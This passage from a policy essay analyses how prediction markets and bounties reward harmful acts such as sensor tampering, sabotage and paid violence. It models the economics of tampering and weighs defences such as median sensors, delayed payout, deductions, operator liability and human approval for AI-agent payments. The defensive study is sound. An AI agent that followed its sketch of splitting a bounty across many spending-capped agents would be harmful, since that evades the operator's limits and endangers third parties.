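A limit that low would also discourage honest research. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren’t popular* (2024) argues that professional traders stay out of small markets because potential profits grow with market size. A 1% advantage in a $1 billion market is worth twice as much as a 10% advantage in a $50 million one. Nobody would spend $2,000 worth of time studying the ferry's maintenance records to collect at most $1,900. Low limits work best for questions that people can answer from what they already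 know.

### Protecting the measurement

US exchanges must already avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate, and Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* mentions a CFTC advisory on contracts "readily susceptible to manipulation". Under the December rule, the agency will also weigh the risk of a corrupted settlement when it reviews a contract. Neither measure specifies how many sensors exchanges should use or how long they should wait before paying.

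The Paris weather bets can illustrate how much these choices could help. Suppose the trader with the $119 bet was a tamperer who considered the punishment equivalent to losing $200,000. The odds and costs are the same as in the earlier calculation, but now apply to each sensor. An exchange could settle on the median of three stations, so that a tamperer had to warm two of them. It could also delay payment while an independent reviewer checked the readings, and correct any false ones. The table assumes the reviewer would catch 80% of tampering.

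| Settlement rule | Chance of collecting | Expected payout | Tampering pays if the chance of punishment is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, immediate payment | 80% | $17,200 | 8.3% |
| Median of three sensors | 64% | $13,800 | 6.3% |
| One sensor, payment after review | 16% | $3,400 | 1.4% |
| Median of three, payment after review | 13% | $2,800 | 0.8% |

Extra sensors help more than the second row suggests, because each visit is another chance to get caught. If a visit carries a 5% risk of punishment, tampering with one sensor is profitable. Tampering with two sensors is unprofitable, because two visits carry a combined risk of nearly 10%, which is above the 6.3% limit.

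The median of several sensors is harder to manipulate than the average. Warming one of three sensors by 4°C raises their average by 1.3°C, which is enough to change the result when each contract covers a one-degree range. The sensors also have to be independent. Three stations that feed one database don't protect against someone who can edit that database. Similarly, ten news sites repeating one correspondent's report are still a single source.

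Averaging over time limits the effect of brief tampering. It has the best evidence of any of these measures, because suspect winnings from bitcoin bets on Polymarket almost disappeared after the site began settling them on averages. In Paris, counting only temperatures that lasted half an hour would have forced the tamperer to stay much longer.

Delayed payment has the unusual advantage of working against anonymous people, because the reviewer only has to find out that a reading is false, not who caused it. At 5% annual interest, waiting two weeks costs an honest winner only about 0.2% of the payout. But the exchange should settle the bet on a corrected reading rather than refund everyone. If it refunded everyone, a losing trader could tamper with the sensor obviously enough to get the bet cancelled.

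A reviewer can also become a target for bribes and threats, as the journalist Emanuel Fabian did. Exchanges could choose reviewers at random and keep their names secret until after payment, though this makes it harder for the public to check their work. None of these measures helps when the measurement is correct, as when Bob has really stopped the ferry and every sensor shows that it isn't running.

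### Bounty terms that exclude harmful methods

The payer of an ordinary bounty can refuse to pay anyone who used an unlawful method. In the earlier example, honest work wins a $10,000 prize 70% of the time and sabotage wins it 90% of the time. If the payer would catch more than 22% of sabotage before paying, a competitor would earn more on average by working honestly, even with no other penalty.

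That protection depends on the competitor having a good chance of winning honestly, which sabotage would put at risk. Someone who can win only by sabotage still has an expected payout of $7,000, even with a 22% chance of losing the prize. The payer could demand a deposit and keep it after any breach. But even if the payer discovered half of all breaches, the deposit would have to be $9,000 to make sabotage unprofitable for them. Many honest competitors couldn't afford that, or wouldn't trust the payer to return it.

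The payer has a conflict of interest too. A payer who likes the result may not ask how the winner got it, and one who wants to save money may falsely claim that the winner broke the rules. An independent judge helps with both problems, especially if a third party already holds the prize money and any amount withheld goes to charity instead of back to the payer.

Deductions for harm can be fairer than cancelling the whole payment. If a competitor loses everything for trampling one flower bed, they have no reason left to spare the others. As with the principal-aligned rules for forecasters, a deduction must be at least as large as what the competitor gains by doing the harm. It also can't exceed the prize plus any deposit, and the payer has to notice the damage. Payers have little reason to look for damage to strangers, so a fair deduction may require a judge who hears complaints from other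 people.

### When proof of method fails

Proof of method works best when the payer can repeat the work. A software project can run a program on its own computers and see whether it fixes the fault. This is stronger evidence than a record of the agent's actions, since an agent can falsify or delete a record. But the test won't show whether the program contains stolen code.

Proof is much weaker for a single past event. A photograph of a lost dog in a park doesn't show how it got there. A finder who can prove they searched the park on Tuesday still can't easily prove they didn't take the dog on Monday. Requiring stricter evidence would also take up honest people's time. If documenting each claim took $50 worth of work, people would stop returning dogs for $20, although some would do it for nothing.

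When claimants control the evidence, as Colombian soldiers did, more paperwork doesn't help unless an outsider examines the scene.

### Paying for information or effort

A payer can avoid many of these problems by paying for work rather than the outcome. Someone who receives a fixed wage for searching a neighbourhood earns the same whether or not the dog turns up, so B for stealing the dog is zero. But the payer then has to choose the searcher, check that they are searching, and pay even if the search fails. Hanoi turned to a rat bounty only after its sewer workers refused to hunt the rats.

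A flat fee can buy information as well. Works in Progress argues that prediction markets on most useful questions need subsidies, and that other ways of gathering information are usually better value. Its claim that few people want to bet in these markets now looks too strong, since trading took off in 2025, after the article came out. But sports reportedly account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, which fits the article's argument that people prefer exciting bets that end quickly. A town would probably learn more about its ferry by paying an engineer to inspect it than by subsidising a market.

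A small bonus for the result can keep some incentive to succeed. It is safest when the payer already knows who is doing the work, because the payer can then watch for harmful methods and refuse to hire that person again.

### Making someone responsible for an agent

Rules for AI agents have to raise r and F for the people behind the agents. One option is to require a named person or company to be responsible for every agent that has a wallet or marketplace account. Krook's proposed strict liability would go further, because operators could no longer escape responsibility by keeping their instructions vague.

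Strict liability could also punish careful operators for mistakes they couldn't have prevented, and it does little if the responsible person has no money. Compulsory insurance would help victims get compensation and give insurers a reason to ask what the agent was allowed to do, just as they already question people who want to insure someone's life.

Operators can limit an agent's spending without a new law. An agent that can spend no more than $100 can't post a $250,000 bounty. But 2,500 such agents could fund the bounty together, as Jim Bell expected thousands of small donors to do. If the limit is daily, a single agent could also spend a large sum over time unless the operator caps the total.

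Human approval brings a person's scruples and fear of punishment back into the decision. Requiring approval only for payments above a certain amount would miss most of the abusive tasks on RentAHuman, which paid less than $25. Better triggers would include payments that nobody can cancel, payments that depend on something happening to another person, and tasks that ask a stranger to find someone. The operator should receive few enough approval requests to read them properly, because an operator whose agent asks for permission 200 times a day will probably start approving everything.

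Rules could require marketplaces to identify the people behind accounts, label tasks posted by software, and compare tasks from the same account. Marketplaces could also make posters state what each task is for. Even with screening like Mehta and Deshkumar's, posters could spread a plan across several sites. These duties are proposals, and the nearest measure already adopted is the CFTC's identity rule, which should make it easier to trace an agent's bets on a registered exchange to an account holder.

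### Payment systems that nobody can stop

Most of these remedies need someone who can refuse, delay or reverse a payment. A smart contract that no one controls will keep paying after a court order, and its creator can leave out deposits, reviews and identity checks. The DEATH BETS Act would apply to registered exchanges, not to a program running on thousands of computers. Safer payment designs also don't help when the payer wants the harm, because that person will choose a different design.

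Authorities can still try to catch the killer, guard the victim, protect the source that reports the result, and identify people when they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. These measures were all possible before anyone regulated prediction markets, and they are weakest when the victim is obscure and the money stays on the blockchain.

Banning contracts on regulated exchanges could also push traders towards such systems. Under its June proposal, the CFTC would consider whether a ban would send trading to less regulated markets overseas, and would count that against the ban. A ban can still reduce harm if most of the money doesn't move. Suppose only a tenth of the money bet against a ferry stoppage moved to an anonymous market, so that Bob could buy 5,000 contracts at 2 cents instead of 50,000. His expected profit would be $2,900, which is less than the $5,000 it costs him to stop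 the ferry, even if nobody could catch him. But a threatening message costs almost nothing to send, so a market of that size could still make sending one profitable.
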